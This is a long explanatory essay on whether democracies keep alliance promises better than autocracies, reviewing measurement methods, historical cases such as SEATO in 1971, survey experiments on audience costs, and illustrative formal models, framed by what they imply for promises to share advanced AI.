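# Are democracies reliable allies? The evidence, and what it implies for promises to share advanced AI

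## What counts as a reliable ally, and how it is measured

Alliance reliability is the extent to which states keep their promises to allies. Political scientists have tried to measure it since about 1980, and they still disagree about whether democracies are more or less reliable than autocracies. The question matters for artificial intelligence because a democracy that gains a large lead in AI might promise other states access to its systems, part of the wealth they produce, or a say over their use. Some proposals for governing AI depend on such a promise. The other states would have to decide whether to believe it while they could still build their own systems or bargain for a firmer commitment.

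There is no long record of promises to share AI, but there is one of alliances, which resemble a sharing promise in one important way, in that the burden comes later. A government signs a treaty in peacetime, when doing so demands little, and has to act on it years afterwards, when an ally is under attack and the people who signed may have left office. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, a paper on how broken commitments affect later ones, most research on whether states keep their commitments has looked at alliances, specifically at what states do when a partner calls on them.

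*International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019) explains that an unreliable ally can leave a state more vulnerable than having no ally, because states often count on an ally's forces and spend less on their own. A state that wound down its AI programme because an ally had promised to share its own would run a similar risk.

### Alliances, alignments and defence pacts

To count alliances, researchers need a more precise definition of an ally than "a friendly state". *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, adopts a definition used by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and her colleagues. Two or more independent states form an alliance when their official representatives sign a written text promising at least one of four things: to help each other in a war, to stay neutral, not to fight one another, or to consult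 in a crisis that could lead to fighting. Because this includes promises not to fight, Germany and the Soviet Union count as allies after their non-aggression treaty of 1939.

A defence pact is an alliance that promises military help if someone attacks a member. An alignment is an expectation of support that isn't written into a treaty. When China and India fought in 1962, the United States had no legal obligation to India, but it concluded that an India overrun by China would cause it great problems. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Washington Special Actions Group Meeting* records Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, recalling this at a White House crisis meeting in 1971. If the United States had done nothing, it would have disappointed India without breaking a treaty.

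Even a defence pact covers only some attacks. An event invokes an alliance when it meets the treaty's conditions for action, which lawyers call the casus foederis. Only then can a state fulfil its obligation by doing what the treaty requires, or violate it by failing to.

A single clause can greatly change what an ally has promised, as the treaty behind the South-East Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) shows. Eight states, including the United States and Pakistan, signed it in Manila in September 1954. In Article IV, which the UK Foreign Office's *The South-East Asia Collective Defence Treaty* (1957) reproduces, each party accepted that an armed attack on another member in the treaty area would endanger its own peace and safety, and agreed that it would then "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Article VIII included the entire territories of the Asian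 members in the treaty area, so it covered Pakistan. But the United States attached an understanding to its signature that its agreement to act applied "only to Communist aggression". If anyone else attacked, it promised to consult.

The restriction was deliberate. *Pentagon Papers Part IV A 1*, part of the Defense Department's internal history of American involvement in Vietnam, lists it among the instructions behind the US position on SEATO. The understanding also applied only to the United States, so the same attack could trigger the treaty for one member but not for another.

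In December 1971 India was at war with Pakistan and close to taking its eastern half. Because India was not a communist state, its attack did not invoke the American promise to act under SEATO. At a crisis meeting that month, David Packard of the Defense Department warned that an Indian success would negate SEATO. When U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department replied that the treaty excluded an Indian attack on Pakistan, Packard answered that "as a practical matter" SEATO would be "down the drain" anyway. Johnson was right about the text, but Packard was talking about what other governments would come to expect of the United States. A state can damage those expectations even if it keeps to the letter of every treaty it has signed.

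The example is clear only if SEATO is the only agreement considered. The United States and Pakistan had also signed an Agreement of Cooperation at Ankara on 5 March 1959, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, asked Nixon for military assistance under its first article, according to the Dhaka Tribune's *Reliable Brokers*. Storm reads that agreement as a commitment to defend Pakistan in the 1971 war. American officials disagreed at the time. Kissinger had read the bilateral treaty and thought the conditions for acting on it were close to being met. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, cited assurances from 1962 that the United States would help Pakistan against Indian aggression. Christopher Van Hollen of the State Department replied that events in 1965 had overtaken those assurances, and that the government's lawyers doubted Pakistan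 had a binding case. SEATO alone gives researchers no American promise to test in 1971, so whether they find one depends on whether they accept Storm's reading of the 1959 agreement.

Early statistical studies mostly measured reliability by whether states joined their allies' wars. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties apply only to particular adversaries or regions, and that many do not require anyone to fight. A state that stays out of a war its treaty doesn't cover hasn't broken its promise, so counting this as a failure makes alliances look less reliable than they are.

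### Three yardsticks

The simplest measure of reliability is how long an alliance lasts. Kurt Gaubatz, one of the first scholars to argue that democracies make more dependable partners, used this measure. It can be applied to any alliance, whether or not a war occurs. But an alliance can last for reasons other than good faith, such as a lasting common enemy, and a short one may have ended only because it had achieved its purpose.

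Other researchers look at how an alliance ends. It can expire, end by agreement, or end because one side breaches it, and only a breach counts as a broken promise. Here too, the treaty's text determines what counts as a breach. SEATO's Article X kept the treaty in force indefinitely but let any member leave one year after giving notice. A member that gave notice and waited the year broke no promise, even if its partners felt abandoned. *Premature Alliance Termination* studies alliances that leaders end before the scheduled date or before the agreed conditions for ending them are met. This category is wider than breach because it includes treaties that the partners renegotiate as well as treaties that one side abandons.

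The most direct measure is whether allies fulfil their obligations in war. Researchers start from a list of wars and note which of the warring states belonged to alliances. They then read the treaties to see whether each war triggered the obligations in them, and check what each ally did. The unit of study, as Storm describes it, is the "alliance performance opportunity", an occasion on which events require an ally to act as it promised. One war can supply several. The United States had defence commitments to both El Salvador and Honduras when they fought the Football War of 1969, so that war counts as two opportunities, even though the United States could not have fought for one ally without fighting the other.

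Different measures of reliability can give opposite results for the same alliance. Suppose states A and B sign a twenty-year defence pact. In the twelfth year a neighbour invades B. The treaty plainly covers the attack, but A sends no soldiers, and B loses a province. Neither state denounces the pact, because B has no better partner and A wants to keep using B's ports. They renew it after twenty years, and it expires on schedule after forty. The alliance looks reliable if we measure how long it lasted or whether it ended in a breach, but not if we measure whether A defended B the one time B needed it.

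For a state deciding whether to rely on a promise, what A did in the twelfth year matters far more than the alliance's formal duration of forty years. But the wartime measure covers only alliances that war has tested, which may not be representative of all alliances (a selection effect). Researchers therefore also use duration and termination, which provide evidence about a much larger set of treaties.

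### The data and the coding rules

Most of the statistical work draws on the same few sources. The Correlates of War data (COW), from a project that began at the University of Michigan in the 1960s, cover wars, alliances and the material power of states. They record who fought whom and who was allied with whom, but sort alliances only into broad types. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions data (ATOP), which Leeds directs, also record what each treaty requires and under what conditions. Version 5.1 covers the content of military alliance agreements that states signed between 1815 and 2018, according to the data catalogue of the Quality of Government Institute (QoG) at the University of Gothenburg. Using ATOP, Storm counts 265 alliances with a defence promise between 1816 and 2003, of which 161 date from 1945 or later.

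Leeds and colleagues count a commitment as honoured if the ally fought on its partner's side as promised, stayed neutral as promised, or fought for its partner after promising only neutrality. They count it as violated if the ally fought against its partner or did not provide military help it had promised.

Researchers also need a threshold for what counts as having fought. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later extended the method to 2003. According to Storm, they used a list of wars between states that caused at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months, and counted a state as a participant if it suffered at least 100 battle deaths or contributed at least 1,000 troops. An ally that ships weapons or sends a fleet to stand offshore scores the same as one that does nothing. Storm thinks this misses a good deal of real support, including support that ends a crisis before it becomes a war. This objection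 is strongest for treaties like SEATO's, which obliged members to "act" without specifying how, how soon or on what scale, and weaker for treaties that plainly promise troops.

A list of wars between states also leaves out attacks by non-state groups. NATO's members invoked Article 5, the mutual defence clause of their treaty, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Storm, that was still the only time they had done so as of 2023, and the count omits it.

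To compare democracies with autocracies, researchers also need a way to tell them apart. Most use the Polity scale, which rates each country's political institutions in each year from -10, the most autocratic, to 10, the most democratic. The rating depends on such things as how a country chooses its leaders, what limits other institutions place on them, and how openly people can compete for power. It does not depend on how the country treats other countries, which would make the comparison circular. Each study then chooses the score at which a country counts as a democracy. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch use 6, which excludes a country that scores 5 even though it may be governed in much the same way as one that scores 6.

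### Reliable towards anyone, or towards each other

The claim that democracies are reliable allies can mean two things. The one-sided version is that democracies keep their promises better than autocracies do, whoever their partner is. The two-sided version is that promises hold better when both partners are democracies, which researchers call joint democracy. The two-sided version could be true because of something in the relationship, such as shared enemies or similar institutions. In that case, it would give an autocracy no reason to trust a democracy's promises.

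Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose democracies keep 90 per cent of their promises to other democracies but only 50 per cent of their promises to autocracies, while autocracies keep 70 per cent of their promises to either. The two-sided claim is then true, but whether the one-sided claim looks true depends on how democracies divide their promises between the two kinds of partner. If they make half to each, they keep 70 per cent overall, the same as autocracies. If they make three-quarters to other democracies, they keep 80 per cent overall and look like the better allies. An autocracy that relied on the 80 per cent figure would be making a mistake, because democracies would still keep only 50 per cent of their promises to autocracies.

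A democracy could promise to share AI with rivals as well as friends, and some of those rivals would be autocracies. To judge the promise, an autocracy needs evidence of how democracies treat partners that are not democracies, because evidence about pairs of democracies is of little use to it.

Gaubatz and Lipson argue that democracies keep their promises to other states better than autocracies do, and Leeds's data on wars before 1945 support them. Gartzke and Gleditsch, using data on wars up to the early 1990s, conclude the opposite.

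## The argument that democracies keep their promises

For most of the history of political writing, the usual view was that popular governments make poor treaty partners. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, illustrates this with an episode from Thucydides. In 411 BC, during a war with Sparta, oligarchs known as the Four Hundred overthrew the Athenian democracy. They told Agis, the Spartan king, that they wanted peace and that he had more reason to negotiate with them than with "the inconstant commons". The reasoning was that a government cannot make lasting promises if it answers to people who can change their minds at any assembly. Agis did not trust the oligarchs either. Thucydides reports that he doubted the city was calm and marched on it, and the Four Hundred lost power within months.

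George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised the Cold War policy of containment, gave a rude later version of this view in lectures published in 1951. He compared a democracy to a huge prehistoric animal with a tiny brain, which ignores its surroundings until something hurts it and then thrashes so violently that it wrecks its own habitat. Kennan was complaining more about inattention than dishonesty, but either can harm a democracy's allies.

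Machiavelli disagreed, though he acknowledged that "all writers" had a low opinion of popular government. He wrote that republics abide by their agreements "far better than do princes". He gave examples, and argued that because a republic takes longer to decide anything, it also takes longer to decide to break its word. Much of the modern argument elaborates on this reasoning.

### Gaubatz's argument

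Gaubatz starts with public opinion, since the traditional complaint assumes that voters' views on foreign policy change erratically. He draws on Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's study of fifty years of American polling, which found that the public's collective views change slowly, and usually in response to events. Individual voters may give different answers from one month to the next, but across millions of people most of these changes cancel out.

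This evidence concerns the public as a whole, but policy depends on which party holds office. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) cites research in which voters sort themselves into two parties that increasingly differ on foreign policy as well as on domestic questions. If two parties are the same size, and 80 per cent of one party's voters support an alliance but only 20 per cent of the other's do, national support could stay at 50 per cent for decades while the government's policy reversed every time the other party won. Stable public opinion is therefore weaker evidence of stable policy in a polarised country than elsewhere.

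There is also a problem from the theory of voting, which is that a majority can be inconsistent even when none of its members is. Imagine a legislature with three equal blocs and three options: keep a defence pact, renegotiate it, or leave it. The blocs rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Keep | Renegotiate | Leave |
| Bloc 2 | Renegotiate | Leave | Keep |
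| Bloc 3 | Leave | Keep | Renegotiate |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer keeping the pact to renegotiating it, blocs 1 and 2 prefer renegotiating to leaving, and blocs 2 and 3 prefer leaving to keeping it. Whatever the policy is, a majority prefers another one, so the country could keep changing its policy even though nobody has changed their mind. Gaubatz replies that non-democracies can cycle in the same way, for example when a junta or politburo has three factions. Legislatures also have rules about who may propose a change and the order of votes, and these usually prevent the cycle.

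Democracies change leaders often, but Gaubatz argues that their promises can outlast the leaders who made them because these changes are regular and limited. The new leader takes office under the same constitution, with much the same civil service, and needs the support of many of the same voters. An autocrat may stay for thirty years, but the regime's whole foreign policy may change when he goes. There is some evidence for this argument. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, cite research in which democracies' trade and their votes in the UN General Assembly stayed fairly constant when leaders changed, while those of non-democracies shifted significantly. However, trade and UN votes are routine, and a new leader who leaves them alone might still refuse to fight a war that a predecessor had promised to fight.

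The weakest step in the argument is Gaubatz's further claim that people who live under the rule of law come to value legal obligation for its own sake and carry that attitude into foreign affairs.

A state that respects the law can also rely on a treaty's exceptions, such as the one that let the United States stay out of Pakistan's war in 1971 without breaking the SEATO treaty. Such a state may be less likely to violate a treaty but no more likely to help when the treaty doesn't require it.

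His last group of reasons builds on Machiavelli's point that republics are slow to act. In a democracy, legislators, courts, officials and organised interests that have come to depend on an agreement all have a say in foreign commitments, so a leader who wants to abandon the agreement has to overcome their opposition. Gaubatz cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast's 1989 study of England after the revolution of 1688, which shows how such limits can strengthen a government. Once Parliament could hold the Crown to its debts, lenders trusted the Crown more and it could borrow far more.

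Gaubatz's article also reports that alliances between democracies have lasted longer than other alliances.

### Divided power

Peter Cowhey made the point about divided power more precisely in *Domestic Institutions and the Credibility of International Commitments* (1993), which compares the United States with Japan. Where a constitution splits authority between a president and two houses of a legislature, a government finds it hard both to make a promise and to take one back. Foreigners can also follow the debate, because the branches argue in public. On this view, the credibility of a promise depends on the kind of democracy making it. Cowhey thought Japan's promises to support an open international order were less credible than America's because its electoral system rewarded politicians for favours to narrow groups and outsiders had trouble seeing how the government reached decisions.

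If a policy change needs the consent of three bodies, and each independently consents half the time, only one proposed change in eight would get through. A single ruler who consents half the time would approve one in two. The three bodies are therefore a quarter as likely as the ruler to approve a proposed promise or a later proposal to undo it.

The symmetry depends on the same bodies having a say in both joining and leaving an alliance, and they may not. The United States can join a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. Yet President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without a Senate vote, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress.

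A deeper problem is that divided power protects the status quo. That helps an ally who fears the government will leave the treaty. But when the ally needs troops or money, the easy course is to do nothing, and each body that could have blocked a withdrawal can also block the help. A divided government could therefore be good at staying in an alliance but poor at acting on it.

Michaela Mattes, as DiGiuseppe and Poast summarise her work, partly answers this by distinguishing defence pacts from pacts that only promise consultation. A defence pact commits future leaders in advance, and it becomes part of the country's law once a legislature ratifies it. A leader who ignores it then has to get round domestic institutions as well as disappoint a foreign partner. A promise to consult binds a successor to very little, so Mattes expects democracies to be more reliable only in defence pacts. DiGiuseppe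 and Poast add that even in defence pacts, domestic institutions make it harder for a state to defect but don't guarantee that it complies.

### Lipson's bargains between democracies

Charles Lipson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, used many of the same ideas to explain why democracies so rarely fight each other. His book *Reliable Partners* (2003) argues that two democracies can make bargains that other pairs of states can't.

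The reasoning builds on James Fearon's work on why states fight even though war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both. They may still fail to agree, for two reasons. First, each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, so neither knows what the other would accept. Second, a deal may not last. If one state is growing and would have an 80 per cent chance of winning next year, it could then expect 70 from a war and would demand at least that much, leaving its neighbour with 30 or less. The neighbour does better by fighting now for its 40, unless it can believe the growing state's promise not to reopen the deal.

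Lipson argues that constitutional democracies solve both problems well. Open debate, a free press and an opposition with reasons to expose the government help a partner judge what the government intends and what it could get its own legislature to accept. Under a constitution, a commitment belongs to the state, so it survives the leader who signed it, and regular elections let a partner see when the next leader is due and roughly who it might be. Leaders who break a public promise also face an audience cost, because voters or rivals at home will hold it against them.

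Lipson confines his main claim to dealings between stable constitutional democracies, which is why the book's subtitle refers to a "separate peace". An autocracy can read a democracy's newspapers, but the democracy can't learn as much in return or be confident that the next ruler will keep the last one's word. The bargain can therefore fail because of the autocracy even if the democracy would have kept its side. This is a two-sided claim, in the terms used earlier, but most of the reasons for it concern only the state making the promise. A constitution that makes treaties outlast the leaders who signed them does so whether the partner is Denmark or Saudi Arabia. If Lipson is right about constitutions, an autocracy should have some reason to trust a democracy's promises. The democracy has less reason to trust the autocracy's, however, so it may never offer any promises of its own.

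The claim about openness has drawn the most direct criticism. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued in 1999, before the book appeared, that open politics can mislead as well as inform. A foreign government that follows a democracy's debates hears legislators, generals, candidates and columnists, and in a crisis it may focus on the most hostile of them. Democracies also keep secrets, particularly about weapons and intelligence, so they may be least open about what a partner most wants to know.

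Another objection is that the partners may have kept their bargains because they wanted the same things. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in 1995 that peace between democracies was clearly distinctive only after 1945, when many of them faced the Soviet Union together. States with a common enemy have little reason to cheat each other, whether or not they are democracies. Lipson's argument depends on cases in which partners kept their promises even though their interests diverged, and those are harder to find.

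Other states behave as though they believe democracies are reliable allies. Using data on military spending and defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, DiGiuseppe and Poast found that states with a democratic ally spent less on their own forces, while having a non-democratic ally made no such difference. They accounted for the possibility that states choose their allies and their budgets together. Even so, the democratic ally in that period was often the United States, and a state might spend less on its army because its ally is strong rather than because its ally is democratic. The result is evidence about what governments expected, and they could have been wrong.

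### Do voters care about the promise?

Political scientists have studied audience costs more than any of the other mechanisms, and researchers can test part of the idea with survey experiments. They give people the same story with one detail changed at random, so any difference in the answers must come from that detail or from chance. This avoids a problem with historical data, where states tend to choose allies they would have helped anyway.

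Tomz and Weeks (2021), in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, ran the first experiments on whether an alliance changes what the public wants. Americans were much more willing to intervene for a country if the United States had an alliance with it. They worried that staying out would hurt their country's reputation, and they thought it had a moral duty to help, out of fairness and loyalty. The alliance made the most difference when the war would be costly, when the United States had little at stake, and when the victim was not a democracy.

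Tomz, Weeks and Bansak (2023) later repeated the test on a much larger scale in *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support*. In May and June 2022, they surveyed more than 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries, with 2,352 in the United States and about 1,000 in each of the others. Respondents imagined a Russian attack on Bosnia, Georgia, Finland or Sweden, none of which was then in NATO. Half read that the country had joined before the attack and half that it had not, and all said whether their own country should use force to defend it. Each respondent then considered a second case with the membership reversed.

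Support for defending the victim was 45 per cent if the victim was outside NATO and 74 per cent if it was a member. The difference was between 23 and 35 percentage points in every country surveyed. For Bosnia and Georgia, membership raised support from 36 to 38 per cent to roughly 70 per cent. Support rose less for Finland and Sweden, because 53 to 55 per cent of voters would have defended them even outside NATO.

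Tomz and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish how reliable an alliance is from how much it increases support for defending a member. Support for defending members was higher for Finland and Sweden, so the promise to them was more reliable. But the promise raised support more for Bosnia and Georgia, because fewer people would have helped them without it. A treaty therefore adds more support for a state that lacks friends in the promising country, though that state can still expect less support in total than one that already has them.

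These are large effects, but the experiment measured support for a hypothetical war. Respondents did not hear about casualties or higher taxes, and Russia had invaded Ukraine only a few months before. They also read that NATO's treaty commits the other members to take "all necessary actions, including the use of armed force". Article 5 actually commits each member to take the action it deems necessary, which gives a reluctant government more discretion. The difference in wording may not matter much, since the paper cites American research in which slightly different descriptions of the obligation produced similar results. But people who want their country to fight may not punish a leader who stays out.

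*Reneging on alliances* (Xu, Quek and Souva, 2023) tested several ways a democratic leader who breaks an alliance commitment might sidestep the blame and reduce the backlash at home. Earlier experiments had suggested that this would be easy. DiGiuseppe and Poast, who call the audience-cost explanation "feeble", cite Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz's finding that leaders can commonly escape punishment by saying that new information had changed their decision. But Xu and colleagues found that tactics which work for a leader who backs down from a public threat did not work for one who broke a formal alliance, which makes the audience-cost mechanism stronger for treaties than for threats. The backlash did shrink, however, when honouring the commitment would have been costly.

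An example with invented numbers shows how much that matters. Suppose a leader faces a political penalty of 10 for abandoning an ally, and fights whenever the war would do less damage than that. The leader then fights a war that does 8 points of damage. Now suppose the penalty falls by half a point for every point of damage the war would do. The penalty for staying out of the same war is only 6, so the leader stays out, and the promise now holds only for wars that do less than about 6.7 points of damage. Voters still care about the commitment, but they are more forgiving when the war would be more damaging, which is when the ally most needs them to hold the leader to it.

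This is consistent with Tomz and Weeks, who found that alliances raised support for war most when the war was costly. A treaty can greatly increase support for an unpopular war and still leave many voters ready to excuse a leader who stays out of it.

DiGiuseppe and Poast mention two more weaknesses. Autocrats can also face audiences, since the leader of a single-party state may depend on party colleagues who could remove him. And according to Joseph Clare, voters punish a leader for abandoning an ally only if they consider the ally strategically important. Similarly, Tomz and colleagues found that the effect of NATO membership varied with voters' opinion of NATO. The effect was 35 points among those who strongly agreed that NATO was good for their own country and smaller among less enthusiastic voters, but there was still some effect among strong sceptics.

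It is also unclear whether democratic publics respond to alliances more than other publics do. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment that Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf ran in six countries. An alliance increased support for intervention most in the United Kingdom, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and least in India and Brazil. The effect was therefore larger in two autocracies than in two large democracies. If democracies have an advantage here, it is that voters can remove a leader who ignores them. Charles University's account of the experiment adds that the effect in the United States used to be much stronger, particularly among Republicans.

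### What each mechanism needs

A private assurance carries no audience cost, because voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard. They may also care less about a public pledge that never became a treaty, such as Western governments' pledges to Ukraine. Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner (2026), in *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, surveyed 10,011 people in five democracies and found that about a quarter in each country showed firm resolve, while another quarter were largely indifferent to the political outcome.

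Voters also have to notice the breach and recognise it as one. They can hardly miss an invasion of an ally, and a formal withdrawal is also visible. That visibility may be why Levin and Kobayashi (2022), in *The art of uncommitment*, found that leaving an alliance in peacetime often hurts an American leader politically. Help that arrives late, or in half the promised amount, is easier to overlook. Even when voters notice, they may take their view of the breach from politicians. In two experiments, *Elite Cues and Public Attitudes Towards Military Alliances* found that party leaders could change opinion on alliances in most wings of their parties, but not among Democrats who firmly supported alliances or Republicans who consistently doubted them. A leader whose own party accepts that the treaty did not apply may face little political risk from other voters.

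Constitutional limits don't depend on voters in this way, but they require a legislature or court able and willing to resist the leader. A legislature can refuse to repeal a law or approve a withdrawal, but it can't command an army. The Taiwan case suggests that American courts are reluctant to decide who may end a treaty, let alone order a president to fight to honor one.

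## The argument that elections weaken a promise

Gaubatz took the long life of alliances between democracies as a sign that democracies keep their word. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argue instead that states write a promise down when others wouldn't otherwise believe it. A state that signs many treaties and keeps them in force for decades may therefore be one whose unwritten assurances others don't much trust.

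Lending works in a similar way. A bank asks for collateral from a borrower whose income looks uncertain but may lend to a long-standing customer without it, so riskier borrowers make most of the pledges. Collateral makes those borrowers safer to lend to than they would otherwise be, but not safer than the customers who pledged nothing.

Gartzke and Gleditsch say that formal commitments leave democracies "most improved", which describes a gain in reliability but not how reliable they become. Suppose a democracy would help a friend in 30 per cent of wars without a treaty and in 60 per cent with one, while an autocracy would help in 70 per cent either way. The autocracy would have no reason to sign a treaty. The democracy would have a good reason to sign, and its friend would have a good reason to keep the treaty, since losing it would halve the chance of help. Every treaty in the data would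 then come from the democracy, even though it would still be the worse ally. But if the treaty raised the democracy's figure to 80 per cent, the pattern of signing would be the same and the democracy would be the better ally.

So neither the number of treaties nor their duration can settle the question. Gartzke and Gleditsch accept this, and say that only evidence can show whether the virtues of democracy outweigh its vices. They looked at whether allies intervened in wars, and concluded that democracies were less reliable. In their theory, a democracy's informal promises might be weak to begin with because governments change and because organised groups have more influence over foreign policy in peacetime than once war is near.

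### A promise that someone else inherits

Elections can weaken a promise because the government that makes it may not be the one that has to keep it. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much this can matter.

Points on a line can represent the possible outcomes of a dispute between an ally and its enemy. The ally wants the outcome at 0, the enemy wants it at 0.8, and a government wants it at x. If the ally wins a war, the government's loss is x, and if the enemy wins, its loss is 0.8 − x. A government at 0 wants what the ally wants, while one at 1/3 only slightly prefers the ally to win.

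When the enemy attacks, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning if the government stays out and a 25 per cent chance if the government intervenes. Intervening lowers the government's payoff by 0.15. Staying out carries no separate penalty unless there is a treaty, in which case the damage to the government's reputation from breaking it lowers the payoff by 0.05.

If the government stays out without a treaty, its expected loss is half of x plus half of 0.8 − x, which comes to 0.40 whatever x is. Breaking a treaty raises that to 0.45. If it fights, its expected loss is three-quarters of x, plus a quarter of 0.8 − x, plus the 0.15 cost of fighting, or 0.35 + 0.5x. Three governments with different positions would then choose as follows:

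| Distance from the ally (x) | Loss from fighting | Loss from staying out without a treaty | Loss from breaking a treaty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Fights either way |
| 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Fights only under a treaty |
| 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Stays out either way |

In general, let c be the enemy's position, w the cost of fighting, r the reputation loss, and d the amount by which intervention lowers the enemy's chance of winning. An allied victory is worth c − 2x more to the government than an enemy victory, so intervention is worth d(c − 2x). A government with a treaty fights if d(c − 2x) exceeds w − r, that is, if x is below (r − w + cd)/(2d). With these numbers the threshold is 0.2. Without a treaty, r is zero and the threshold falls to 0.1.

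If an election replaces the government, and the successor's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it will be below 0.1 with probability 0.3 and below 0.2 with probability 0.6. The treaty therefore doubles the ally's chance of getting help, from 0.3 to 0.6, but 40 per cent of successors would still renege.

A leader who expects to stay in office, by contrast, knows his own x. If it is below 0.2, he can sign and will later honour the treaty. If it is above 0.2, he would break the treaty and suffer for it, so he doesn't sign. He therefore keeps every treaty he signs. He need not be more honest than the democrat, who may have signed in good faith and then lost to somebody who never agreed with the treaty.

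Turnover can also lead a government to make promises that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose a government at 0.05 expects to lose office before a war that nothing can prevent. If it signs a treaty, its successor will fight with probability 0.6 and otherwise break the treaty. The signers put the loss at 0.375 if the successor fights and 0.45 if it breaks the treaty, for an average of 0.405. Without a treaty their average loss is about 0.393, so they would do better not to sign. But if they don't care about the reputation loss, because it will fall on the rivals who beat them, their average loss under the treaty drops to 0.385, and they sign.

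Comparing an elected government with a leader who stays in office overstates the reliability of autocracies, because autocrats also lose power. Suppose that an autocrat's replacement could hold any position from 0 to 1, including one well over on the enemy's side, and that only a fifth of such replacements would honour the treaty. If the original autocrat has a probability s of still being in power when war comes, the treaty holds with probability s + 0.2(1 − s), which equals the democracy's 0.6 when s is one half. Autocracies are then the better allies only if the leader who signed is more likely than not to still be in power when war comes, and some treaties last for decades. If an autocrat's successor comes from the same narrow range as an elected one, though, the autocracy is always at least as reliable in this model. How far policy moves when the leader changes therefore matters as much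 as how often the leader changes.

### When the enemy chooses the moment

The argument so far takes the war as given, but enemies usually choose when to attack, and they can take election results into account. Suppose victory is worth 0.8 to the enemy and fighting a war means losses of 0.3. Against the ally alone, the enemy has an even chance of winning. That chance is worth 0.4, more than the losses, so it attacks. If the successor would intervene, the enemy's chance of winning is worth only 0.2, so it does not attack.

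Suppose a hundred democracies each have a treaty to defend an ally, and each has a newly elected government whose position on the treaty is clear to the enemy. Sixty of the governments would honour the treaty, so nobody attacks their allies. The other forty would not, and the enemy attacks their allies. A researcher who studied only the treaties tested by war would find forty tests and forty violations. The measured rate of fulfilment would be zero, although most of the hundred governments would have kept their word.

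The treaties have still done a lot of good. Without them, only thirty governments would have helped, and the enemy would have attacked seventy allies instead of forty. The thirty allies that the treaties saved don't appear in any list of wars because they were never attacked.

If a leader signs only treaties he will honour, they always deter this enemy from attacking, so there is no wartime record of whether he keeps them.

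Real enemies make mistakes, which reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. If one enemy in ten attacks regardless of what it expects the ally to do, the sixty willing governments face six wars and fight in all of them. The record then contains 46 wars and six kept promises, or 13 per cent, although 60 per cent of the governments would have kept their promise. The stable leaders would have a perfect record in the few wars they faced. The democracies in this example are less reliable, but counting only wars makes the gap look far wider than it is. The size of this effect in the historical data depends on how well enemies could predict what allies would do.

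Lipson thinks open politics makes a democracy a better partner because others can see what it intends, but an enemy can see it too. Suppose the enemy knows only that 60 per cent of successors would intervene, and cannot tell which kind it faces. Its chance of winning is then 35 per cent, worth 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 it would lose by fighting, so it never attacks. With these numbers, a government that hides its intentions protects all hundred allies, compared with sixty for one that debates them openly. The result would change if the enemy lost less by fighting, but it isn't obvious that an ally gains when everyone can see how firm its protector is.

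### Promises that few people were watching

A democracy might promise more than it later delivers even if no government ever lost an election. Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that taking part in policymaking requires effort, which organised groups can make more easily. Most voters have little reason to spend time following foreign policy for the sake of a treaty that may never matter. A company that sells weapons to the ally, or an association of emigrants from that country, has much more reason to do so.

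An example with invented numbers shows how the balance of influence can shift. Suppose a voter needs 1 unit of effort to learn what a proposed treaty involves, and a war under the treaty would harm her by 10 units. If she thinks the chance of war is 5 per cent, her expected stake is 0.5, which is less than the effort required, so she doesn't study the treaty. A group with 40 at stake has an expected stake of 2, so it studies the text and lobbies for the version it likes. Then an enemy masses troops on the ally's border. The voter's expected stake rises to nearly 10, so she starts paying attention, and politicians who could ignore her when they signed no longer can.

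On the same line as before, suppose the group is at 0.05 and the typical voter at 0.25. A government that follows the group will sign the treaty, since the group would fight for the ally anyway. When war comes, the same government follows the voter. She would lose 0.475 if it fought and 0.45 if it broke the treaty, so it doesn't defend the ally, even though its leader and party haven't changed.

For this reason, a partner can't protect itself just by dealing with leaders who look secure in office. It would do better to check whether anyone outside the lobbies noticed the treaty when the government signed it. A vigorous public debate over ratification might produce a narrower treaty, or none, but any treaty that passed would be closer to what voters would support in a war.

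The weak point is the assumption that the promise has little effect on how voters judge the war. In experiments by Tomz and Weeks, people became much more willing to fight for a country when they learned that it was an ally. In the model, that means a larger reputation loss, r, and a small increase would be enough. A voter at 0.25 prefers to honour the treaty once r exceeds 0.075, compared with the 0.05 assumed so far. But Xu and colleagues found that the backlash against a leader who reneges shrinks when keeping the promise would require large sacrifices, which lowers r in exactly the wars where the ally needs it to be high.

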